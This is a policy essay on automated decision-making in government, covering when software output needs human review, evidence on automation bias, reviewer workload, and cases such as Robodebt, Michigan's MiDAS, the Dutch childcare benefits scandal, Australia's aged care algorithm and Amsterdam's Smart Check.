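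The rule's most serious weakness is that it puts a price on every harm. The agency pays for the review, while the claimant bears most of the harm from a wrong refusal, so the agency has a reason to set *C* too low. If it counts only the £200 of staff time needed to correct a refusal, the tolerated gap in the second example rises from 0.5 to 20 percentage points. Claimants are not asked to set that figure, though one who loses a home would reasonably dispute it.

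Even an accurate value for *C* doesn't solve the problem, because if the machine makes fewer errors than the reviewer, *p* − *q* is negative and the rule favours automation however large *C* is. The rule would let software refuse disability benefits because officials make slightly more errors. Those errors are a good reason to improve the officials' work, and perhaps to have software check it, but the claimant still has an interest in having someone listen to the facts and answer for the decision. Agencies should therefore use the rule for sorting, coding and similar work, and decide which harms are outside it before calculating a threshold.

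### Redaction in King County

King County, which includes Seattle, has tried AI on several kinds of paperwork but has so far kept a person reviewing every item. One prototype removes sensitive information from older residents' applications for a property tax exemption. In StateTech's *State and Local Agencies Deploy Artificial Intelligence for Document Processing* (2025), Grace Preyapongpisan, the county's director of data strategy and operations, said the prototype had worked on 96 per cent of documents and cut redaction time from 30 minutes per application to under five seconds. She added that no pilot would go into production without a human reviewer "to validate everything".

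The five seconds don't include the reviewer's time. If checking an application takes ten minutes, the county still saves 20 minutes. Without a reliable score for each document, staff have to read all of them, because any document could be among the 4 per cent that failed. A threshold would save more time only if the failures were concentrated among the low-scoring documents.

The 96 per cent figure also combines two kinds of mistake. If the software blacks out too much, a clerk can go back to the original, but if the county releases a document with a bank account number still visible, the disclosure can't be undone. The federal Department of Labor rates its own tool for removing personal data as high-impact but gives the injury coder a lower rating. King County's choice to check everything is safer, at least until it knows how often the software misses something it should black out.

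The county has also built a prototype that sorts enquiries from its website's contact form. This is a better candidate for a threshold, because a misdirected enquiry exposes nothing to the public and staff can pass it on. Slides by Smith (2024) describe a third tool, which reads medical examiners' reports and proposes codes for a state database. Its users approve or reject each code. It then covered only seven fields out of hundreds. If the county records those approvals and rejections, it will learn which of the seven fields the tool could eventually fill without review.

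King County's caution seems to be deliberate policy. Its acting technology chief, Stephen Heard, was among the Washington officials who said AI should help people make decisions and deliver services but not replace them, according to TVW's *AI, Data and Transparency* (2025). This caution is sensible for redaction but could become expensive for enquiries about opening hours, and the county may want to relax it once it has enough results.

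### Finding vulnerable people in the post

Sorting letters can also be high-stakes work. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays most of the country's benefits, receives about 25,000 letters a day that are not on its forms. Some are from people who are suicidal, destitute or living with an abusive partner. Staff used to take weeks to read the letters, and people in urgent need could wait too long for help, according to Booth (2025), in *White Mail The DWP's automated letter reader*.

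The Department for Work and Pensions now has software read its incoming letters first. Its published record of the system, *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, describes a language model that scores how well each letter fits themes such as financial hardship or self-harm. Letters that suggest vulnerability go on a daily list. Staff look through the list and pass cases to the teams that handle the claims or offer specialist support. The software labels the remaining letters by subject, such as a change of address.

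A human checks every letter that the software flags, so the dangerous mistakes are among the letters that it doesn't flag. A false alarm takes a few minutes of someone's time, whereas a missed letter waits in the ordinary queue while its writer goes without help. If a miss is even 200 times as bad as an unnecessary check, DWP should flag every letter with more than a 0.5 per cent chance of coming from someone in danger, although most of the flagged letters would then be false alarms.

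Overall accuracy would be a poor measure of such a system. Suppose 250 of the day's 25,000 letters are from people who need urgent help, and the software finds 225 of them with no false alarms. It has handled 99.9 per cent of the letters correctly but missed 25 people in one day. DWP therefore needs to measure recall, the share of vulnerable people that the software finds. Precision, the share of flagged letters that need attention, matters much less.

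DWP says it measured both during testing but publishes neither figure. It reports that precision improved after it adjusted the thresholds. Raising a threshold usually improves precision, but it also makes the software miss more people, so the change may have made the tool worse at its main job.

The test material was also limited. Developers used at least 15 synthetic documents per theme, some public examples and two real letters with personal details removed. Even if the software found all 15 letters on a theme, it could miss as many as 18 per cent of similar letters once in use. Real letters are harder to classify, because someone in despair may write about a gas bill for two pages and hint at suicide only at the end, by saying the bill won't matter for much longer.

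After launch, DWP had staff review the model's output every day. Reading flagged letters reveals only false alarms, so trained staff should also read a random sample of unflagged letters in full to find any the model missed. Vulnerable people will be rare in that sample, so DWP should also trace claimants who later turned out to be in crisis and check whether the model had failed to flag their letters.

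In DWP's defence, the software doesn't decide anyone's benefit, and the department says its existing casework continues alongside it. Flagged letters may get people help weeks sooner, and anyone whose letter the software misses should be no worse off than before, as long as staff keep reading unflagged letters as carefully as they used to. But staff may start to assume that an unflagged letter is safe, or managers may cut the time for reading it. The people affected are unlikely to notice, because they never learn that software scanned their letter and they have no decision to appeal.

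DWP stated in its record that it had identified no key risk at any stage. It should at least have listed missed letters, particularly as it is extending the approach. A similar tool now scans the roughly two million messages a month that people on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, send through their online accounts, according to PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025). If one message in 1,000 came from someone at risk and the tool found 90 per cent of them, it would miss 200 of these messages a month.

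## Making human review effective

A person who approves a benefit refusal or reads a sample of letters protects people only if they notice when the software is wrong. In the 1990s, psychologists found that pilots in highly automated cockpits relied on the aircraft's alerts and stopped looking for problems themselves. The evidence since then gives an agency little reason to assume that a review works just because someone carries it out.

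Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the software didn't flag it, as when a clerk sets aside a desperate letter that a scanner marked as routine. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output despite evidence against it, for example by stopping a payment because of earnings that belong to someone else with the same name. People can also reject good advice, often after seeing the software make a mistake, which psychologists call algorithm aversion.

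### Evidence that reviewers miss errors

In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen asked online workers to predict whether criminal defendants would miss court or reoffend before trial. Workers who saw a statistical model's risk score still predicted less accurately than the model alone. They also judged both the model's accuracy and their own poorly. The score tended to raise their predictions for Black defendants and lower them for white defendants. The workers had no legal training and only a short description of each defendant, so trained officials with a full file might do better.

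*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments with officials in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. Participants received a prediction attributed to either an algorithm or a human expert, and they followed it about equally often in both cases. In the second experiment, they followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a social group.

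The third experiment, with civil servants, found no such pattern. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, that alertness may fade. The experiments also don't show that officials catch errors, because someone who defers equally to experts and algorithms will still approve a wrong output from either.

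The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were in tasks that involved making decisions rather than creating something. When people alone were better than the AI alone, the combination tended to beat both.

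Human review can increase the total number of errors even if reviewers catch many of the software's mistakes. Suppose software gets 500 of 10,000 cases wrong. Reviewers correct 200 of these, but they also overrule 3 per cent of the 9,500 correct outputs, which adds 285 new errors. The agency ends up with 585 errors instead of 500. It may still be better off if the reviewers mostly prevent wrongful refusals and their own mistakes are small overpayments, so it needs to count wrongful refusals and overpayments separately.

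Outside the laboratory, the best-known failure of human review is in Poland, where from 2014 job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three groups. The score came from 24 pieces of data, and the group determined what help a person could apply for. About 30 per cent of people were in the group that got very little. Clerks could change the result, but according to early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. Most lacked time to consider the decision and feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned it.

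Reviewers should rarely overrule a system that is rarely wrong, so a low override rate doesn't prove that review is failing. Suppose a share *e* of outputs are wrong, reviewers catch a share *d* of those, and they mistakenly overrule a share *f* of the correct ones. The override rate is then *ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*. The table shows four very different situations that all produce a rate of 1 per cent if reviewers never overrule a correct output.

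| Outputs that are wrong | Errors that reviewers catch | Override rate | Wrong decisions that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 1% | None |
| 2% | 50% | 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 9% |
| 20% | 5% | 1% | 19% |

Poland was probably not in the top row. In the government's own evaluation, 44 per cent of job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. Staff who thought so little of the tool would presumably have overruled it more often if they had felt free to.

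Organisations' reports of their own checks are even harder to interpret. The ICO cites a survey in which 84 per cent of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, 67 per cent said they did so significantly, and 2 per cent reported no oversight. These figures measure effort, and the organisations may not know how many errors they miss.

### Recent experiments

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would resist software that discriminated. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes a summer 2023 experiment with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan. A third of the participants worked alone, a third had advice from a "fair"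 model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" model that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the generic model as readily as the fair one. Those who worked alone favoured women, those with the fair model showed no gender preference, and those with the generic model favoured men. Neither group followed the advice closely. Even when a model rated one applicant two grades above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call the behaviour algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. An agency could easily mistake such frequent disagreement for independent judgement, even though the generic model's preference for men still affected participants' choices.

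The incentives may have contributed, since most participants would have earned more by following either model and they got no reward for treating applicants fairly. But many workplaces have similar incentives. In follow-up interviews, participants said they put their employer's interests above their own idea of fairness, and they asked for better guidance on when to override the model.

Experience with a tool may make reviewers worse at catching its mistakes. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, an opinion piece that gives no figures, Spatola (2026) reports that people in his experiments came to rely more on tools that gave direct answers than on tools that helped them deliberate. When a tool later gave wrong guidance, those who relied on it missed even obvious errors. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, another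 opinion piece by researchers, describes an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. If both findings hold in offices, a reviewer who passes a test of catching the tool's mistakes in the first week may fail it a year later.

Training may make reviewers less prone to automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found the military group less prone to it. The academy selects its students, though, so some of the difference may have existed before they arrived. The experiment also suggests that reducing automation bias doesn't necessarily reduce algorithm aversion. A course that only taught caseworkers to distrust software could lead them to ignore correct warnings.

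### The call screeners in Allegheny County

The strongest evidence in favour of human review comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county began giving them risk scores from 1 to 20, which a statistical model calculated from administrative records. If the model put a child in the highest risk band for being taken into care, a screener needed a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

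A fault then caused some database queries to return zeros, so the screeners sometimes saw the wrong score. Researchers could not have shown staff false scores on purpose, because a wrong decision might have left a child in danger. The county disclosed the fault, and De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the displayed scores with those the model should have produced.

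When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, screeners sent almost 60 per cent of calls to investigation if the score was too low, and around 30 per cent otherwise. The investigations appeared to confirm their judgement, as more than half of the families with wrongly low scores went on to receive services, compared with 15 per cent of the other families in the same range.

In their later, more cautious analysis, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) point out that the fault did not occur at random, so the families with wrongly low scores may have differed from the rest in ways that made them riskier. The comparison therefore can't show that screeners realised a score was wrong, but it does show that they used other information and didn't simply follow the score. They didn't ignore the tool either. After its launch, they investigated 77 per cent of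 the cases the model placed in the top band, up from 65 per cent.

The screeners also limited the racial disparity the model would have produced. Using the displayed scores alone to pick the same number of cases would have sent 66 per cent of calls involving Black children to investigation, compared with 51 per cent of other calls. With screeners deciding, the figures were 62 and 53 per cent, a gap of 9 points instead of 15. The gap had also been 9 points before the tool was introduced, so the screeners kept it from growing but didn't reduce it.

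Their main advantage over other reviewers was information the model didn't have. They had heard the caller, and they could look up the correct records when the model had received zeros. In the European experiment, by design, participants had the same facts as the models. Reviewers with no extra information can do little more than repeat the model's calculation, usually less accurately.

The screeners also had time to look at the records, and many had learned to read them before there was a score. This experience disappears as staff leave, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start after a tool's launch would do as well. An agency can preserve some of it by having new staff first decide cases without the tool.

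Reviewers with independent information may still defer to a recommendation. Polish clerks interviewed unemployed people themselves but accepted almost every result because they lacked the time and backing to do otherwise. Judges in Maryland had case files and long experience when officials gave them miscalculated sentencing recommendations. Fogliato and colleagues cite a 2012 study that found the judges became more lenient when a recommendation for a violent offence was mistakenly low, although they tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high. People had made those arithmetic errors, so an official-looking number can mislead reviewers whether or not software produced it.

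### Twenty-four seconds a case

Before an agency buys any software, it can work out whether its reviewers will have enough time for each case. If ten reviewers each have 400 minutes a day for casework and the system produces 10,000 cases a day, they have 24 seconds a case. That might be long enough to check that a letter is addressed to the right person, but not to open a wage record, compare it with a claim and read the claimant's explanation.

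If a proper review takes six minutes, 10,000 cases a day need 1,000 hours of work, or 150 reviewers. The ten existing reviewers can do about 666 such reviews a day, less than 7 per cent of the total. An agency that keeps ten reviewers and promises that a person checks every case has in effect chosen 24-second reviews. Fogliato and colleagues summarise research linking time pressure and complex tasks to greater reliance on software, so such short reviews are likely to be least effective on the difficult cases that need them most.

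Managers should base the six-minute figure on a trial rather than on the budget. They can give experienced staff complete files, some with known errors, and measure how long the staff take to find the errors. They should also leave spare time for busy days. If the average workload fills all 4,000 minutes, any busier day will leave a backlog, and reviewers will feel pressure to clear it by reading less.

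### Designing the review

Good evidence from Allegheny County supports giving reviewers access to the source documents. The reviewer of a benefit refusal should be able to open the wage record, the claim form and the claimant's letters from the same screen as the software's output. A summary isn't enough, because the software may have read the wrong record or left out the sentence that explains the record.

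Explanations of how the software reached its output are less reliable. The Allegheny tool showed only a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that displaying the inputs might have helped screeners spot the zeros, but might equally have persuaded them not to look at the original records. Spatola, citing an analysis from Stanford, writes that explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, such as when using the explanation takes less effort than doing the task unaided. A link from "earned £900 in March" to the payslip saves the reviewer effort, but a list of 40 weighted factors probably doesn't.

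Many designers also want reviewers to reach their own view before they see the AI's output. In principle this prevents the output from influencing them, but Fogliato and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed. It also takes longer, because reviewers have to work through the whole case even when the answer is obvious. It is therefore better used for serious refusals and a random sample of other cases than for every case.

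Recording the reviewer's answer both before and after the output appears also lets managers find cases where the reviewer switched from a right answer to a wrong one, which they couldn't identify from final decisions alone. Suppose reviewers judge 200 cases before seeing the output, and the software is wrong in 20 of them. Reviewers initially get 15 of those 20 right, but switch to the wrong answer in six after seeing the output. In the other 180 cases, the software helps them correct 12 of their own mistakes. Overall, six more cases are decided correctly, but managers should look closely at the six people whose cases went wrong because the reviewer followed the software.

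Reviewers also need to be able to overrule the tool without being penalised, as the Polish clerks' fear of their supervisors shows. Even a mild obstacle may matter. In Allegheny County, screeners who needed a supervisor's approval to overrule the tool showed a slight tendency towards automation bias, though Fogliato and colleagues treat this as a hint because it rests on only 41 cases with a wrong flag. The county had a reason to require approval, since failing to investigate could leave a child in danger. A benefits agency should require a signature to stop a payment rather than to dismiss a fraud alert.

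Reviewers still need scrutiny even if they face no penalty for their decisions. Psychologists have found that people show less automation bias when they expect to account for what they decide, so the agency should ask reviewers to justify a sample of their decisions on the evidence, whether or not they agreed with the software. If reviewers only have to explain disagreements, agreeing is quicker. A reviewer must also be able to change the outcome, which staff in Australia's planned disability assessments could not do.

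The agency tests whether reviewers are still looking for errors by putting cases with known mistakes into the queue and counting how many they catch. This directly measures *d* in the formula above. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) provides part of the case for such tests. People searching cluttered images for objects missed 7 per cent of them when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. Reading a claim is a different task, but when the software is accurate, reviewers are also looking for something rare.

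A reviewer who catches 35 of 50 planted errors has a measured rate of 70 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 81 per cent. That range is too wide to rank colleagues, though ten reviewers' combined results would give a useful figure for the team. If the whole team misses one type of error, the cause is probably the screen or the workload. Staff should know that the agency plants errors, and the software must remove each test case before it can affect a real claimant.

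The evidence for rotating reviewers is less direct. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched a pointer for occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half-hour. Casework is more varied than watching a pointer, so benefits offices shouldn't treat the half-hour as a rule. Moving staff between reviewing and ordinary casework is still sensible, because it breaks up the monotony and keeps them in practice at deciding cases unaided. The agency should avoid moving them so often that they don't learn to spot suspicious claims.

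Managers need to check acceptances as well as overrides. A wrong acceptance is harder to notice than an override because nobody has disagreed with the system, so it looks like any other finished case. A second official should decide a random sample of both again, without seeing the software's output or the first reviewer's answer. Checking only overrides would miss every error that the first reviewer accepted, and staff might reasonably take it as a warning not to overrule the software.

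Some faults can't be seen in a single case. One choice of a man over a woman may be fair, and a preference shows only across hundreds of choices. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates real-time oversight of individual outputs from systemic oversight, in which developers or others look for drift and unfairness across many decisions. It adds a compliance layer to enforce legal and contractual duties. The framework comes from a seminar of researchers in several disciplines and isn't evidence that the layers work, but it doesn't rely on caseworkers to detect patterns they can't see in individual cases.

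The same aggregate check should cover the reviewers. In the European experiment, participants chose applicants partly according to their own preferences, whichever model they had. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends clear guidelines on when to override, continuous monitoring of outcomes, and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. A useful guideline would name the evidence that justifies an override, such as a payslip that contradicts the database, because telling anxious clerks to use their judgement gives them no protection.

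These measures work only in a workplace that supports them. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) found that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all shaped how frontline staff oversaw the Polish profiling system. A better interface would not have helped a clerk who had little time for each case and a supervisor who disliked exceptions.

### When review is the bottleneck

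Some US officials now say that government can't keep a person involved in every AI process. Ankur Saini, a technology chief at the Department of Transportation, wants AI agents to help check motor carriers, the firms that run trucks and buses. One of the department's agencies carries out about 500,000 inspections a year in a sector with around seven million drivers, and it believes many fraudulent carriers escape detection. If a person must always be involved, Saini said, that person "will always be your limiting factor," according to FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop*.

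In FedScoop's *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, said that cuts had left his department without the staff and contract support for human review. He wanted AI tools to do the work and then report back.

Other officials disagreed. At the same event as Saini, Tiffany Swygert of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services said her agency's work was too complex for AI to replace people, and an Energy Department official said the department would never remove people from the process. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection who spoke alongside Rojas, said an agency remains responsible for whatever its AI does.

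Saini and Rojas are right that a 24-second review costs money and catches little, and it can make a system look safer than it is. Ben Green makes a similar criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), arguing that people can't perform the oversight such policies expect and that the policies then lend legitimacy to faulty algorithms. But the expense of reviewing a decision well doesn't make it any safer to automate. An agency that can't afford good review still has to reduce the number of reviews, limit what the system may do, or leave the system switched off.

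Reviewing fewer cases can make the reviews more effective. Suppose the software in the earlier example is allowed to grant claims on its own but must send every proposed refusal to an official, and 600 of the 10,000 daily cases are proposed refusals. At six minutes each, these take 3,600 of the ten reviewers' 4,000 minutes. In the remaining 400 minutes, the reviewers can check 66 grants chosen at random, or about 1,300 over 20 working days. If 2 per cent of grants are wrong, a careful check of that sample should find about 26 errors, enough to reveal a common cause. An official would read the file before any claim was refused, and the agency would need no extra staff.

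This arrangement fails if the software proposes far more refusals than expected. With 3,000 a day, the reviewers would have 80 seconds for each. Once the day's review capacity is full, the system should hold any further refusals while existing payments continue. Otherwise, a fault that doubled the number of refusals would leave reviewers half as much time per case to notice it.

The two officials proposed narrower authority for agents than the headlines suggest. Saini gave the example of an agent asking a carrier for documents, and he limited his proposal to "benign decisions". Rojas wanted agents to have minimal privileges, and only where the agency had good risk management and network security. An agent can request a missing certificate without approval if the carrier can easily reply. But an inspector should decide whether to declare the carrier fraudulent, because that could close a business.

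The bottleneck may also be smaller than it sounds. If each of the 500,000 inspections needed one six-minute review, the work would take 50,000 hours a year. A reviewer who works 400 minutes a day for 220 days provides nearly 1,500 hours, so the agency would need about 34 reviewers. Checking seven million drivers once a year at the same rate would take nearly 480 reviewers. Congress may still be unwilling to pay for 34 salaries, but if the agency published the number instead of just calling the work "untenable", others could judge whether the saving is worth the risk.

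Sometimes neither change is enough. An agency shouldn't deploy a system if every output is an adverse decision that needs careful judgement and the agency can't pay for the reviewers. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to show evidence that people can oversee it as planned, before the public reviews the proposal.

The main argument against such a strict rule is that going without the software also harms people. Claimants wait longer, fraudulent carriers stay on the road, and existing manual decisions may be no better than the ones the agency refuses to automate. An agency that follows the rule can still run the software on past cases, or let it gather documents for officials who decide unaided, and learn how often it would have been wrong without anyone losing a payment. Poland's government instead used its system on real people for years and decided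 to abandon profiling only after the Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that parliament should have specified in law which data the tool could use.

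## Decisions on benefits

A benefit claim involves about seven actions, from intake to the recovery of any overpayment, and an agency can set the software's authority separately for each. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues) points out that reviews of past failures in Michigan and the Netherlands often found too much emphasis on the decision and too little on the steps before and after it. The division below also covers those steps.

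| Action | Authority for the software | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Register the claim and ask for missing documents alone, but never close an incomplete claim | Staff can fix most mistakes before they affect a payment |
| Reading evidence | Propose figures, each linked to its source document | One misread payslip makes every later step wrong |
| Applying rules | Act alone where the rule leaves no judgement | Staff can test the results against worked examples |
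| Granting | Act alone up to a cap on amount and duration | The claimant gets the money sooner, and sampling can find errors |
| Refusing | Prepare the file; an official decides | The loss may be severe, and the claimant may not spot the error |
| Suspending | Alert an official while payment continues | The claimant would lose income before anyone had established the facts |
| Reclaiming | Calculate the sum; an official decides whether the person owes it and whether to recover it | The agency has to prove the debt, and the person has usually spent the money |

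Reading evidence and applying rules require different software. A language model can find the earnings figure on a photographed payslip, but a program with hand-written rules should calculate the entitlement, because staff can trace each result to a rule. The New Zealand Government makes a similar distinction in a note on its 2026 welfare law, saying that the automated decision-making the law allows is not generative AI. The agency can also easily check the payslip figures by showing them to the claimant, who knows most about them, and asking whether they are right.

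An agency can't rely on published test scores to choose a language model for this work. Rystrøm and colleagues reviewed more than 1,300 papers on tests for AI agents and found none that combined realistic public-sector tasks with measures of cost and fairness. The agency will have to test the model on claims it has handled in the past.

### Debts without evidence

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, misinterpreted income data. People on benefits had to report their earnings each fortnight, but the tax office's data often gave only a total for the year. The scheme spread that total evenly across the fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the person had to explain the difference. If they gave no explanation that the agency accepted, the agency used the average to calculate a debt.

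Suppose someone receives A$500 a fortnight for half the year and has no earnings, then finds a job and earns A$26,000 in the other half. The average is A$1,000 a fortnight for the whole year. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the scheme concludes that the agency overpaid A$450 in each of 13 fortnights. It demands A$5,850 from a person who reported everything correctly. (The benefit rules here are simplified.)

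Before Robodebt, staff used legal powers to get payroll records from employers. Under Robodebt, claimants had to find old payslips themselves, sometimes from businesses that had closed. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it said that debts totalling at least A$1.76 billion had been raised against about 433,000 people without a legal basis. *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions*, the policy paper behind Chaney's bill, lists mental distress and, in some cases, links to suicide among the effects (Chaney, 2026).

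An official who approved each debt would have caught few errors if the screen showed only average earnings. A fixed limit would have worked better, barring the software from proposing a debt for any fortnight for which it held no earnings record.

Michigan's unemployment agency went further and automated its findings of fraud. Its MiDAS system, launched in October 2013, looked for mismatches between claimants' and employers' records and sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had ten days to reply, but many of the questionnaires went to online accounts they no longer used. If a claimant didn't reply, the system could issue a fraud finding without any official seeing the case. State law allowed a penalty of four times the disputed sum, and the agency collected by taking wages and tax refunds.

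A mismatch shows only that two records differ. Fraud also requires intent, and a person's failure to answer a question they never saw is not evidence of intent. The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings issued up to August 2015. It reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 that the computer had made alone and 44 per cent of the 22,589 that involved staff. The two groups may have contained different kinds of case, so the gap doesn't measure how much the staff helped, but their involvement still left many wrong findings in place.

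### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, families were ruined even though staff handled the flagged cases. From 2013 the tax authority used a model that learned from past cases to score applications for childcare benefit, and officials checked those with the highest risk scores. Not having Dutch nationality raised the score, which the country's data protection authority later found to be unlawful discrimination. The officials were not told why a case had scored highly, so they knew only that the model had rated the family as high-risk.

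Most of the damage came at the last step, where the authority interpreted the law as all or nothing. A parent who failed to prove part of the childcare costs could lose the whole year's benefit. A parent who received €10,000 and was €200 short on their own contribution could get a bill for the full €10,000. The highest administrative court accepted this interpretation until October 2019.

Some of the worst treatment didn't involve the model. The National Ombudsman's 2017 report on the affair concerned 232 families. Officials had stopped these families' payments because they suspected the childminding agency the families used. A parliamentary inquiry in 2020 called the treatment of parents an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned in January 2021.

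Better software would have referred fewer innocent families to officials, but those it did refer would have faced the same rule. The rule should have limited the amount the authority could reclaim to the sum the parent wasn't entitled to. That limit has to apply to officials as well as the software.

### Australia's aged care tool

Since 1 November 2025, an algorithm has made the final decision on how much home care the Australian government will fund for an older person. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then assigns a funding level, and another sets the person's priority in the queue. The funding algorithm applies rules set out in the Aged Care Rules 2025, and the health department objected when a journalist called it AI, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question*.

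According to an internal email in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), officials called assessment delegates formally decide the funding level, but they must use the method in the rules. A delegate who approves a level is therefore in effect confirming the algorithm's result. Under the department's *My Aged Care Assessor Portal User Guide 10* (2026), clinical delegates can approve every level, while non-clinical delegates can approve only entry-level help, equipment and home modifications.

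The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, confirmed this in a report on 26 October 2026. The law gives assessors no authority to replace a result, even one they judge clinically inappropriate, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Assessors still gather the information, prepare the support plan and approve some services within the limits the software sets, according to SocialMag's *Aide à domicile*. The government decided to remove the override in the lead-up to its 2024–25 budget, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*.

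Australia's eight aged care funding levels run from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, and an error of one level can cost a person between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. The same article reports that experts estimated how much support each set of answers called for, and that no public study has compared those estimates with the care people turned out to need.

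Nobody has established how often the tool is wrong. The Ombudsman found the tool's administration unreasonable but didn't test its clinical results. About 800 people had asked for a review by April 2026, and Liao later reported in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that requests had risen nearly sixfold. Those figures are concerning, but they don't measure the error rate. The department cites 22,000 trials of the questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. The Ombudsman replied that the trials were done with earlier versions of the tool and under earlier law.

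The department fixes the results on the grounds that funding is limited and a standard method shares it out consistently. The argument is serious. Assessors differ in generosity, and if each could raise a client's level at will, people with stricter assessors would wait longer for what remained. But consistency helps only if the standard is right, and the department could stay consistent while allowing overrides that require written reasons and a second clinician's agreement. Those reasons would also help the department learn which of its rules fail.

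The department's first change in 2026 let assessors reopen an assessment and amend the answers. Experts quoted in The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* called this a "workaround". Amending the answers fixes errors caused by wrong answers. But if the answers are right and the formula gives them too little weight, an assessor can change the result only by recording something untrue. The false answer also hides the fault in the formula from anyone who studies the data.

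According to Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, the government announced that it would change the law to let humans intervene on both funding and priority when a result is clearly wrong. On 6 October the department published information about the funding algorithm, but the Ombudsman said it was unclear whether outside experts could use this information to reproduce results. A review process for exceptional circumstances should open in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms is due in the first half of that year.

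The Ombudsman wants delegates to be able to substitute their own decision whenever a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation. In November a Senate committee also called for an override at the point of assessment, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. This differs from the government's plan in a way that matters, because a person whose result is one level too low loses thousands of dollars a year even if the result isn't "clearly" incorrect.

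### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam took far more care with Smart Check, a model meant to select which welfare applications to investigate before the city paid. It could not refuse anyone, because officials investigated the applications it flagged. The model used 15 characteristics and left out nationality and gender. Its developers chose a type of model that shows how much each characteristic adds to the score. The city also consulted outside experts and a council of benefit recipients, which opposed the project.

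Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw examined the project in 2025. An early version had wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones, even though it didn't use nationality. Other characteristics, such as a person's past contact with the welfare office, can partly stand in for nationality. The developers reweighted the training cases until the difference had nearly disappeared.

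The city then ran the model on real applications in 2023. Bias reappeared in the opposite direction, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often. It would also have sent more people to investigation than caseworkers did, without finding problems more accurately. The city dropped the model after spending about €500,000.

A correction fitted to old cases can fail on new ones, because both the applicants and the officials' habits change. Amsterdam discovered this in a pilot rather than through a scandal, which is a good argument for its safeguards. The benefit recipients instead questioned why the city was spending money on suspecting applicants, and making the score fairer would not have resolved that objection.

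### Caseworkers with chatbots

Language models bring a different risk, because caseworkers now use them to look up rules rather than to score people. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper on access to US food assistance, cites a randomised controlled trial in which chatbots helped caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbots were accurate. Answering a factual question, such as whether a student's grant counts as income, is a much narrower task than deciding a claim, so the result supports little more than using chatbots to look up rules.

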